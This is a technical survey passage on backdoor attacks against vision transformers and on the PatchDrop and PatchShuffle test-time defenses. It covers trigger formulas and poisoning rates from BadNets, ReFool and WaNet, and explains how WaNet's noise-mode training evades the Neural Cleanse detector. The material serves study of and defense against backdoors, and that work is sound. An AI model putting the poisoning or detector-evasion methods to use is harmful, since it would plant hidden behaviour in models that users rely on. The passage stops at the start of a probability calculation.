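# Patch-dropping and patch-shuffling defenses against backdoors in vision transformers

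## Backdoors, vision transformers and the idea of testing an image by disturbing its patches

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. In an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the rule is to output a label chosen by the attacker, called the target class, whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one on pictures without the trigger, so checking its accuracy on ordinary test pictures does not reveal the backdoor.

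Most users lack the data and computing power to train a large model, so they hand the job to a cloud provider or download a finished model and adapt it, which exposes them to backdoors. Vision transformers, a design for image models that dates from 2020, now form the visual part of most systems that handle images and text together. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes these systems' exposure to backdoors to their reliance on pretrained models from third parties. In 2022, researchers at Baidu proposed a defense suited to vision transformers that randomly removes or reorders patches of the input image and checks whether the label changes.

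### What a trigger looks like

In the usual attack, the attacker takes a small share of the training images, adds the trigger to each and changes their labels to the target class. The trigger is then the one thing these images have in common that predicts their label, and ordinary training does the rest. The Baidu group, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, describe the altered image with a standard formula:

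x' = x(1 − m) + Δm

Here x is the clean image as an array of pixel values, Δ is the trigger pattern, m is a mask of the same size, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Pixels come from the trigger where m is 1 and from the original image where m is 0. A mask that is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere gives a local trigger, such as a sticker in a corner. The mask can also take values in between. With m = 0.2 everywhere, each pixel is 80% of its original value plus 20% of the trigger's, which gives an image-wide trigger. The literature calls these two kinds "patch-based" and "blending-based" triggers. The first name is confusing because "patch" also means one of the squares into which a vision transformer cuts its input.

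The classic local trigger comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues first backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel did not get the attacker's label. They then backdoored a traffic-sign classifier with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the model classified 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it on it.

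ReFool, the attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, hides the trigger in something cameras record all the time, the faint reflection on a pane of glass. The altered image is x' = x + x_R ⊗ k, where x_R is some other picture and the kernel k dims, blurs or doubles it. In the simplest case k is just a brightness factor between 0.05 and 0.4. The attack draws on a pool of reflections, so no fixed Δ exists. Liu and colleagues altered only images that already belonged to the target class and left every label as it was, so a person checking labels would see no mistake. With at most 3.27% of the training images altered, the trigger still produced the target class at least 75% of the time on all their datasets. (Doan and colleagues, when they borrowed ReFool for their own tests, changed the labels too.)

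Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warp the whole image instead of adding a pattern to it. A fixed warping field M specifies, for each pixel of the new image, the nearby point of the old image from which to take its value, so x' = W(x, M), with no mask and no Δ. They build M by smoothing a coarse grid of small random shifts. Forty people who had studied how the attack works still misjudged 28% of images when sorting genuine traffic signs from warped ones, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier triggers in the same test. The formula with the mask is exact for local triggers but only approximate for these two image-wide ones. The trigger's location matters for a test on patches, because a sticker in a corner touches one patch or a handful, whereas a reflection or a warp can leave traces in nearly all of them.

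### From image to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design for processing text, to images with as few changes as they could. Text comes as a sequence of words, so to get a sequence from a picture, the model cuts it into equal squares called patches. Cutting a picture of 224×224 pixels into patches of 16×16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a single vector, the token for that patch. The model also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes the label from that token alone after the last layer.

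A token does not itself encode where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that differs from position to position. At the start of training these vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model must learn from examples which positions are neighbours.

Layers of self-attention then mix the tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives a score for how much token j matters to token i. The softmax function turns the 197 scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer updates token i with the weighted sum of all the value vectors. The base-size model has twelve layers, each of which runs twelve of these computations, called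 heads, in parallel.

A convolutional network, the older standard for images, slides small filters over the picture, so each unit in a layer depends only on a small window of the layer below. Information from opposite corners can be combined only after many layers. Because the same filter applies at every position, a shape that moves across the picture produces the same response in a different place. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have locality built into every layer, while self-attention in a vision transformer is global from the first layer. A token from a corner patch can therefore affect the class token immediately.

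That openness seems to help attackers. Doan and colleagues poisoned under 10% of the training images and fine-tuned two kinds of vision transformer on three small datasets. BadNets-style local triggers then produced the target class for 95.6% to 98.5% of images, and WaNet's warp did so for 98.3% or more. Convolutional networks were about as vulnerable to the warp and mostly a little less vulnerable to the local trigger. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues tested a harder attack, in which only 600 images, 0.05% of the large ImageNet collection, were poisoned and only the model's final layer was trained. The local trigger succeeded on 69.6% of images for the base-size vision transformer and on 52% to 63% for three convolutional networks. When they replaced self-attention in a smaller vision transformer with a fixed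 mixing of tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4%. They suspect that attention lets a few tokens dominate the result. But the modified model was also 5.5 points less accurate on clean images, so part of the drop may reflect a weaker model.

### Attackers and defenders

The defender in this literature has a model that may contain a backdoor and does not know what the trigger looks like. The defender also has a small set of images known to be clean, fewer than 1,000 in the experiments of Doan and colleagues. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call such a set a standard assumption in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses. The defenses discussed here do not use examples of triggered images, which an attacker has no reason to supply.

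Some attackers can only poison data, slipping altered images into a training set that the victim then uses to train the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change the dataset at will but has no access to the model's architecture or to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Doan and colleagues assume the same limits. Other attackers train the model and deliver it finished. Gu and colleagues allow such an attacker to change the data and the training settings, or even to set the model's weights by hand.

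The difference matters because an attacker who runs the training can make the model evade a known defense. Nguyen and Tran found that a WaNet model trained in the standard way had learned small pixel artifacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse, a popular detector, caught it. They added a "noise mode", which trains the model on other random warps with the correct labels, so that only the exact warp M triggers the backdoor. The resulting models passed Neural Cleanse. In principle, the attacker could go further and add passing a particular test to the training objective. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) criticizes defense papers for rarely studying attackers with this much control. A good detection rate against poisoned data is therefore weak evidence about a downloaded model, and downloaded models are where Huang and colleagues see the risk.

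### Four measures

The attack and the detector are each measured by two numbers. For example, a backdoored classifier might have ten classes and be tested on 1,000 clean images, 100 per class.

- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 950 right, clean accuracy is 95%.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The tester adds the trigger to the 900 images from the other nine classes (the remaining 100 would count as successes for free). If 882 come out as the target class, the rate is 98%.
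- Detection rate is the share of triggered images that the defense flags. If it flags 810 of the 900, the rate is 90%.
- False-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the defense flags. If it flags 50 of the 1,000, the rate is 5%.

Triggers are presumably rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 images in a stream of 100,000 carry a trigger and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 clean images, so more than 98% of its alarms are false.

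Doan and colleagues use their detection terms inconsistently. In their main text, "true negative rate" means the share of clean images that pass, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus that figure. In one caption they define it as a rate of mis-detection, which is the reverse, and elsewhere they call a wrongly flagged clean image a "false negative".

### From overlaid pictures to disturbed patches

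A defender can clean the training data or inspect the model before using it. Test-time detection instead checks each image as it arrives, without changing the model. The best-known method of this kind, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), relies on strong triggers overriding whatever else is in the picture. It makes many copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean picture and runs them all through the model. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets a variety of labels. When the 8 carries a trigger, a small square in the corner, and the model has a backdoor to the digit 7, every blend is labeled 7. *STRIP* treats an image as suspicious if its predictions stay too stable under this heavy disturbance.

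STRIP measures this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of blended copies and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. H is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class for each copy. H therefore measures how confident the model is on each blend, not whether it predicts the same class for all of them, although the two tend to go together in practice. The defender computes H for some clean images, sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them fall below it, and flags any image that scores below the threshold.

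With 100 copies per image and a false-alarm rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues detected every triggered image in their main tests on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on traffic signs. For handwritten digits with the corner square, their table shows a detection rate of 98.15%, which contradicts their statement that misses always stay below 1% at this setting. On traffic signs, ten copies were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 that an ordinary prediction took. All the models were convolutional networks.

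According to Abad and colleagues, STRIP is one of the three defenses that researchers most often use as baselines. It works only if the trigger still functions after the image is blended with another. Nguyen and Tran showed that blending destroys WaNet's warp, so a triggered image has about the same entropy as a clean one. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for triggers that the attacker has deliberately made fragile. These triggers succeed less often, and under disturbance their entropy overlaps with that of clean images. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that STRIP can also miss triggers that work only on images from certain classes.

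Doan and colleagues kept the idea of disturbing the image and predicting again, but chose disturbances that match how a vision transformer takes in an image. PatchDrop removes randomly chosen patches. PatchShuffle randomly reorders the patches before the model adds the position embeddings, so a patch that moves gets the embedding of its new place. The defender repeats each disturbance T times and, instead of measuring entropy, records a flip count, the number of trials in which the disturbed image gets a different label from the original.

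A low count under PatchShuffle is suspicious for much the same reason as in STRIP: shuffling ruins the content of a clean image, while an image-wide trigger survives in the pieces. Under PatchDrop, a high count is suspicious because removing patches often damages or deletes a local trigger, which changes the label from the target class to another. The defense flags an image if either count crosses its threshold, so the defender does not have to guess the type of trigger. PatchDrop can separate backdoored images from clean ones only if the clean ones mostly keep their labels when patches are removed. This holds much more often for vision transformers than for convolutional networks.

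## Why vision transformers tolerate missing or shuffled patches better than convolutional networks

Researchers measured the tolerance that PatchDrop depends on before anyone used it to look for backdoors. The best-known measurements come from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which tested models without backdoors.

### The occlusion and shuffling experiments

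Naseer and colleagues tested models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, where a random guess among the 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. They divided each image into the usual 14 × 14 grid of patches, set all the pixels in randomly chosen patches to zero, and checked whether the model still gave the right label. They called this procedure PatchDrop, a name that Doan and colleagues later used for their detection test.

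With half of the patches blanked, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network of almost the same size (23 million parameters against 22 million), classified 0.1% correctly, which is no better than guessing. The larger DeiT-B dropped from 81.7% on whole images to 75.5% with half the patches blanked, and still reached 37% with 90% blanked. With 80% blanked, DeiT models reached up to about 60%, while ResNet50 was at zero. RegNetY, a newer family of convolutional networks, did somewhat better than ResNet50, but the smallest DeiT model beat all three RegNetY versions tested.

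The test could favor vision transformers because the blanked squares coincide exactly with the patches into which these models cut the image. To check this, Naseer and colleagues shifted the squares out of alignment with the patches, tried other grids, and blanked single pixels scattered over the image. The transformers stayed ahead each time, although their accuracy fell when single pixels were blanked, and one very large model, ViT-L, lost a lot of accuracy when the squares were shifted. The transformers' lead shrank considerably on a coarse grid of 4×4 squares, which Naseer and colleagues attribute to large blanks removing everything that identifies the object, a loss no model can make up for.

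Blanking patches changes the internal features of DeiT-B much less than those of ResNet50. The correlation between DeiT-B's final class tokens for a whole image and for the same image after blanking was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches missing and 0.77 with half missing. For the corresponding features of ResNet50, it was 0.32 and 0.13, so losing a quarter of the patches changes most of what ResNet50 computes about an image.

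The shuffling experiment cut each image into squares and put them back in random order. The DeiT models again lost less accuracy than the convolutional networks. The transformers did best when the shuffled squares were exactly the model's own patches, because each patch then keeps its content and only its position changes. A related test shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and put it in one corner of a black 224×224 frame. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% accuracy, with almost no difference between corners, and ResNet50 got 5.4%.

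### Attention over a set of tokens

Much of the explanation follows from how self-attention works. With vⱼ for the value vector of token j and sᵢⱼ for the score between token i's query and token j's key, the weighted sum for token i is:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The sums run over however many tokens there are. Suppose one deletes a set D of tokens before the first layer. The scores between the remaining tokens stay the same, and the softmax function spreads the freed weight over them in proportion:

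a′ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (1 − Σₖ∈D aᵢₖ)

If the deleted tokens held 30% of the weight, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This formula is exact only in the first layer, because tokens in deeper layers have mixed with fewer others and so differ themselves. The other part of a transformer layer is a small network that processes each token separately, so it does not depend on the number of tokens either. A model trained on 197 tokens therefore runs unmodified on 99. The label may still be wrong, since the deleted patches may have contained the object, but the remaining patches still carry real image content.

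The order of the tokens does not matter to attention either. Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be a matrix that reorders the rows but leaves the class token where it is. For the whole layer,

Attention(X) = softmax(XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ / √d) XW_V

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If PX replaces X, the table of scores S becomes PSPᵀ. Softmax works row by row, so it turns this into P·softmax(S)·Pᵀ, and the Pᵀ cancels the P in front of the values. The result is Attention(PX) = P·Attention(X). Reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else, and the class token ends up with exactly the same vector. A vision transformer without position embeddings would therefore give a shuffled image the same label as the original every time.

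Only the position embeddings break this symmetry. If E is the matrix of embeddings, the model's input after shuffling is PX + E, which equals P(X + PᵀE). By the argument above, the leading P has no effect on the class token. Shuffling the patches is therefore equivalent to leaving them in place and scrambling the position embeddings. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also point out this equivalence in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*. How much shuffling degrades a model's performance depends on how much the model has learned to rely on those embeddings.

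Vision transformers do not seem to rely much on position embeddings. Naseer and colleagues tested a model without them, and it classified whole images reasonably well and lost less accuracy under shuffling than the version that had them. They conclude that the embeddings do not explain how these models cope with missing patches, for example by helping later layers fill in the gaps. They may well be right, but the experiment shuffled patches and removed none, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly.

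Global attention also helps. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, argue that it lets a model focus immediately on whatever small region is visible, while a convolutional network also has to process the blanked pixels. The attention maps of Naseer and colleagues are consistent with this. In DeiT-B, the early layers spread their attention across the whole image, and the later layers attend mostly to the patches that are still visible.

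### False edges

A convolutional network cannot skip part of its input because its filters need a value at every position, so removing a patch means replacing its pixels with other values. Filters that detect edges and corners also respond to the borders of the replaced square, and later layers combine these responses as if they came from objects.

A 14×14 grid of patches has 364 borders between neighboring patches. If half of the patches are blanked at random, about 183 of these borders separate a blank patch from a visible one. Each creates a false edge 16 pixels long, for a total of about 2,900 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Blanking half of a 4×4 grid removes the same area but creates only about 700 pixels of false edge, which may be a second reason why the transformers' lead shrank on the coarse grid. Shuffling is worse, because nearly all 364 borders then join patches that do not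 belong together. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites the same discontinuities, along with the mixing of foreground and background, as reasons for not using patch shuffling to study how models recognize shapes.

False edges affect a vision transformer much less if they fall between its patches. It turns each patch into a token separately, so no token contains the false edge. This protection is lost when the disturbance cuts through patches, which is consistent with the lower accuracy when scattered single pixels are disturbed.

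Averaging the final features over all positions does not seem to explain why ResNet50 tolerates missing patches less well than vision transformers do. Averaging counts features from blanked areas as much as any others, while a vision transformer with a class token can give them less weight. But Naseer and colleagues also tested Swin, a transformer that has no class token and averages all its tokens at the end, and found it far more tolerant than ResNet50.

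### Blanking a patch and deleting its token

So far, "missing" has meant either blanked or deleted. Naseer and colleagues blanked patches for both the transformers and the convolutional networks. A blanked patch still yields a token. If all its pixels are zero, the token holds little besides the position embedding, but it has a key and a value, and softmax never gives it a weight of exactly zero. The model must therefore have learned to give such tokens low attention scores. Deleting the token avoids this problem, but is possible only in models that operate on a set of tokens.

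Many tools for explaining a model's decision remove parts of an image and measure how the output changes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) therefore compared how the two architectures handle missing patches in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed 16×16-pixel patches from ImageNet pictures by painting the patches black for a ResNet-50 and deleting the tokens for a small vision transformer, ViT-S. The remaining tokens kept their original position embeddings. With half of the patches black, the ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, an effect the paper calls missingness bias. A picture with a random pattern of black squares does look a bit like a crossword. In one example, the ResNet-50 labeled a partly blacked-out flatworm a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing.

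Three further findings make it hard to explain the errors by lost content alone. The ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant regions first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones, whereas the transformer tended to switch to a related class when it changed its label. The results were similar whether they painted the squares black, in the average color of the data set or in random colors. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a blurred square still shows roughly what was there.

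This bias would ruin PatchDrop on a standard ResNet-50, where clean images change their labels often as well.

Jain and colleagues compared deleting patches with blacking them out on ViT-S. Deleting worked better, but even with black patches the transformer did far better than the ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues found hardly any difference in accuracy between the two methods. Their defense against stickers that fool a classifier takes a vote over many copies of an image, each black except for a narrow column. It adds position embeddings to all patches, discards the tokens of the entirely black ones and passes the rest through the attention layers. However, they had trained their models on images with black areas, while the models Jain and colleagues compared were trained without them. Training on blank patches presumably teaches a model to give them little weight, so that deleting them improves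 only speed.

Leaving out patches speeds up a vision transformer considerably, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. In *Collapse of Patches* (2025), a vision transformer still classified 70.6% of images correctly with 78% of the patches left out, which cut attention computation by about 95%. This is a favorable case, because the model had trained with missing patches and a ranking decided which ones to leave out. PatchDrop deletes patches at random, which is harder for the model to handle.

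### Labels that survive scrambling

Qin and colleagues argue that vision transformers' tolerance of shuffled patches is partly a weakness. They tested models that Google had trained on up to 14 million images, using pictures whose patches they had shuffled, rotated individually by random quarter turns, or partly replaced by filling the center with patches from the margin. People usually could not recognize what the altered pictures showed, but the models' accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, and they often assigned the original label, such as magpie, with high confidence. The models must therefore rely on features that survive inside single patches, such as texture and color, and that mean little to people without the original arrangement.

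To find out how good these features are, Qin and colleagues trained a base-size vision transformer only on images with shuffled patches, then tested it on intact ones. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.1%, 5 percentage points below the same model trained normally. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it scored 17 points lower than the normal model, a drop of close to half. Local features are thus enough for photographs like those the model trained on, but work much less well when the style changes.

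An experiment by Naseer and colleagues supports this. They trained DeiT models on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the natural texture of every image, which forces a model to learn shapes. When patches were shuffled, these models lost about as much accuracy as a ResNet50 trained on the same images, or more. The advantage disappeared although the architecture was unchanged, so at least for shuffling, the tolerance depends on which features the model has learned to use.

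Qin and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by showing the model scrambled pictures during training and penalizing confident answers to them. With rotated patches, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R and from 50.8% to 52.4% on artificially corrupted pictures. These small gains suggest that reliance on local features is only one of several reasons these models fail on unfamiliar pictures.

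Tolerance of shuffling, unlike tolerance of missing patches, works against the defender, because PatchShuffle relies on shuffling to change the model's labels for clean images. If the model still labels a clean image of a magpie as a magpie after shuffling, the defense may wrongly flag the image as backdoored.

### Architecture or training recipe

The comparison between 70% and 0.1% is not quite fair, because DeiT was trained on pictures with parts missing and ResNet50 was not. In one of their tables, Naseer and colleagues list the DeiT models as trained with augmentation, meaning artificial changes to the training pictures, and ResNet50 as trained without it. The DeiT recipe includes random erasing, which paints over a random rectangle of a training picture, and CutMix, which replaces a rectangle with a piece of another picture.

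Jain and colleagues found evidence that both architecture and training matter. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S with the same two basic augmentations, random crops and horizontal flips, so neither model had seen erased rectangles. The transformer was still much more tolerant of missing patches, even when they were black rather than deleted, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. But when they retrained the ResNet-50 with half of the patches black in every picture, it lost most of its sensitivity to missing patches. The transformer, retrained in the corresponding way, behaved much as before. A convolutional network can therefore learn to tolerate missing patches, while a vision transformer seems to have most of that ability without special training.

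Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, including all the augmentation. They then applied strong versions of 15 natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to random patches in 10,000 pictures that both models had classified correctly. With 96 of the 196 patches damaged, ResNet50 got 18.2% of the pictures wrong and DeiT-small 7.4%. With 160 damaged, the error rates were 43.4% and 22.1%. Damaged patches still show something, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for blanked patches. Still, with the same training, the transformer made about half as many mistakes, a solid advantage but far smaller than the gap between 70% and 0.1% for blanked patches.

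The same experiments also showed a weakness in vision transformers. When an attacker could optimize the pixels of a single patch to cause an error, DeiT-small failed on 61.5% of pictures and ResNet50 on 30.6%. Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both this weakness and the transformer's tolerance of noisy patches to attention, which gives little weight to a patch of noise but can give a lot to a patch designed to attract it. This fits the suspicion of Subramanya and colleagues that attention lets a few tokens dominate the result in a backdoored model.

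Other comparisons with matched training measured robustness to unfamiliar or corrupted pictures, so they apply to missing patches only by analogy. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe were as robust to adversarial attacks as transformers, but attributed the transformers' better results on unfamiliar pictures to self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a ResNet trained for 300 epochs with the DeiT recipe was also clearly less robust than DeiT. The researchers then closed the gap without attention by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters and removing some of the activation and normalization layers. If the same is true for missing patches, cutting the input into patches may matter as much as attention.

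Pre-training on more data also narrows the gap. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared a large vision transformer with BiT, an enlarged ResNet, both of which Google had pre-trained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet. They blanked square regions in 1,000 test images. With half of the area blank, the transformer's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and BiT's from 79% to 52%, so the transformer kept 73% of its original accuracy and BiT kept 66%. The shape of the blanks may explain part of the narrower gap, though, since larger connected regions create fewer false edges than scattered patches do.

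*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organization TNO, better separates the effects of architecture and pre-training. It compares a convolutional and a transformer model of similar size from the CLIP family, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Both had an accuracy of 34.8% on the study's 18 vehicle types. The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each picture with gray, averaged the accuracy over all levels, and expressed it as a share of the accuracy on whole pictures. When the gray area advanced from one side, the convolutional model scored 72.2% and the transformer 74.8%. With random squares from a 10×10 grid, they scored 48.9% and 64.5%, and with specks like snow, 38.2% and 60.0%. The data set is small, and each test was run only once. Still, the transformer's lead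 was larger with squares and specks, as it would be if false edges were the cause. Since both models had the same pre-training, the architecture seems to be responsible for a good part of the difference.

The case for the training recipe is stronger for shuffling. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 pictures from 16 broad categories into 3×3 and 6×6 grids, shuffled the squares, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

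| Model | Type | Accuracy kept, 3×3 grid | Accuracy kept, 6×6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | convolutional | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern recipe | convolutional | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | convolutional | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ConvMixer | convolutional | 92.0% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ViT | transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| DeiT | transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% |
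| CLIP ViT | transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| Humans | | 96.5% | 76.3% |

The two ResNet50 rows have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the modern training recipe more than doubles the result on the finer grid, bringing ResNet50 level with the plain vision transformer. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the weakness of older convolutional networks lies in their training, which goes a little far. DeiT, also trained with a modern recipe, still leads the better ResNet50 by 11 points, and EfficientNet does worse than the ResNet50 with basic training. Burgert and colleagues also concede that better training guarantees nothing, and that some recipes include augmentations that resemble the shuffling test. The squares of the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and cut through the transformers' 16-pixel patches, so this test is harder on a vision transformer than one that moves whole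 patches, as PatchShuffle does.

Filter size does not explain the results in the table either. ConvMixer, which has 7×7 filters, falls well short of the ResNet50 with the modern recipe, whose filters are mostly 3×3 or smaller. ConvNeXtV2 also has 7×7 filters and does only slightly better than that ResNet50.

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues disputed how Burgert and colleagues compared the loss of shape with the loss of texture, because the two disturbances may destroy different amounts of information. They replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, which creates no false edges, and the transformers still generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks. False edges are therefore probably not the only reason the two families differ, though Jiang and colleagues warn that the transformers' advantage can depend strongly on the training recipe.

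This tolerance also varies a good deal among vision transformers. In *Growing to See* (2026), a model trained with a method called Stacking kept about 75% of its accuracy with half of the input masked, while the baseline kept about 52%. *CODI* (2026) reports that a new method of training without labels improved tolerance of randomly missing patches, especially when many were missing, and slightly improved tolerance of shuffling.

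Fine-tuning can undo some of this tolerance. van Woerden and colleagues took a CLIP-type transformer and trained only a new final layer on their vehicle pictures. Accuracy on whole pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of that accuracy kept on snowy pictures, averaged over all snow levels, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Average accuracy on snowy pictures therefore hardly changed, going from about 30% to about 32%. Training the whole model kept 44.5%, which was still less than the original model. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on small data sets, as most users of a downloaded model would, so a defender has to measure how often clean images change their labels on the fine-tuned model.

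## PatchDrop: random removal of patches as a test for local triggers

PatchDrop works if randomly removing a few patches destroys a local trigger much more often than it destroys the object in the image. Suppose an image has 64 patches, with the object filling six and the trigger filling one. Dropping six patches at random removes the trigger in about 1 trial in 11, but removes more than half of the object in only about 1 trial in 3,000.

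### The procedure

The defender first runs the image x through the model F and notes the label. The next step is to lay a grid of l × l equal squares over the image, which gives L = l² patches, pick M of them at random, remove their content and classify what is left. The defender repeats this T times with a new random choice each time. The flip count is

F_d(x) = Σₜ 1[F(Rₜ(x)) ≠ F(x)], t = 1, …, T

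where Rₜ(x) is the image with the patches of trial t removed, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Dividing F_d by T gives an estimate of the probability that a random removal changes the label.

PatchDrop compares each trial with the model's own first answer, so the defender does not need to know the image's true label. A clean image gets a count of zero if the model gives the same answer in every trial, even if that answer is wrong. PatchDrop needs only the model's labels, so it works on a model that the defender can query but not inspect. Huang and colleagues point out that it does not apply to models that write captions or answer questions, but they still use it as a baseline for classifiers.

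Doan and colleagues state that the grid does not have to match the patches into which the model cuts its input, and the 8×8 grid on which they tested the number of dropped patches does not match the usual patches. On a 224×224-pixel picture, each square of this grid is 28 pixels wide, while the patches of a standard vision transformer are 16 pixels wide. Each square therefore completely covers only one of the model's patches and cuts through three to eight others. The defender cannot remove such a square by deleting tokens and has to fill the empty pixels with some value. The model then receives patches that are partly picture and partly filler, with false edges inside them.

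Removed patches can simply be filled with black, as Naseer and colleagues did in their occlusion experiments. Others use the average color of the data set, which becomes zero after the usual input normalization. Besides random removal, Naseer and colleagues had versions that removed the most or least important parts of an image. Doan and colleagues adopted only random removal, which suits a defender who does not know where a trigger might be.

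### Accuracy and attack success as patches disappear

Before turning this into a detector, Doan and colleagues measured how clean accuracy and attack success rate change as M grows. They used BadNets triggers to backdoor a vision transformer and three convolutional networks: VGG11, an older design; ResNet18, a small ResNet; and BiT, the enlarged ResNet. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The networks started from quite different levels, which matters for reading the curves. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent, with no patches removed.

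| Data set | Vision transformer | VGG11 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9 / 98.5 | 93.4 / 97.0 | 98.5 / 97.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.7 / 96.5 | 98.1 / 91.2 | 98.7 / 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 86.5 / 98.0 | 61.9 / 88.6 | 81.0 / 96.9 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the transformer's clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half of the image removed. It fell more on TinyImageNet. Attack success on the transformer dropped sharply after even a small part of the image was removed. The detector uses the resulting wide gap between clean accuracy and attack success.

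The convolutional networks lost clean accuracy much faster than the transformer, while attack success against them fell less. In several experiments, attack success even rose again as Doan and colleagues removed more patches.

That rise is odd, because removing more of the image can only make the trigger more likely to be gone. Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks base their predictions on smaller regions of the image than vision transformers do, and that backdoors also depend on small regions. This would explain why the transformer's clean accuracy holds up better, but it does not explain the rise, since a network that depends on a small trigger still needs that trigger to be in the image.

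A more likely cause is that attack success counts every triggered image classified as the target class, whatever the reason. Jain and colleagues found that black squares push a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, toward unrelated classes. If the target class is one of the classes favored in this way, attack success rises with or without a trigger. The backdoor itself could also cause this shift, because the BadNets trigger in these experiments is a small square in a corner, and a network trained to react to a square may react to some of the blank ones. A simple check would be to count how many clean images receive the target label at the same level of removal. The plots of Doan and colleagues do not include that count, so the high attack success of the convolutional networks is poor evidence that their backdoors survive the loss of the trigger.

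### How often a trial removes the trigger

The chance that a trial removes the trigger can be calculated by counting, assuming that each trial drops M of the L patches uniformly at random without replacement and that the backdoor fails as soon as it loses a patch it needs. This calculation is not from Doan and colleagues.

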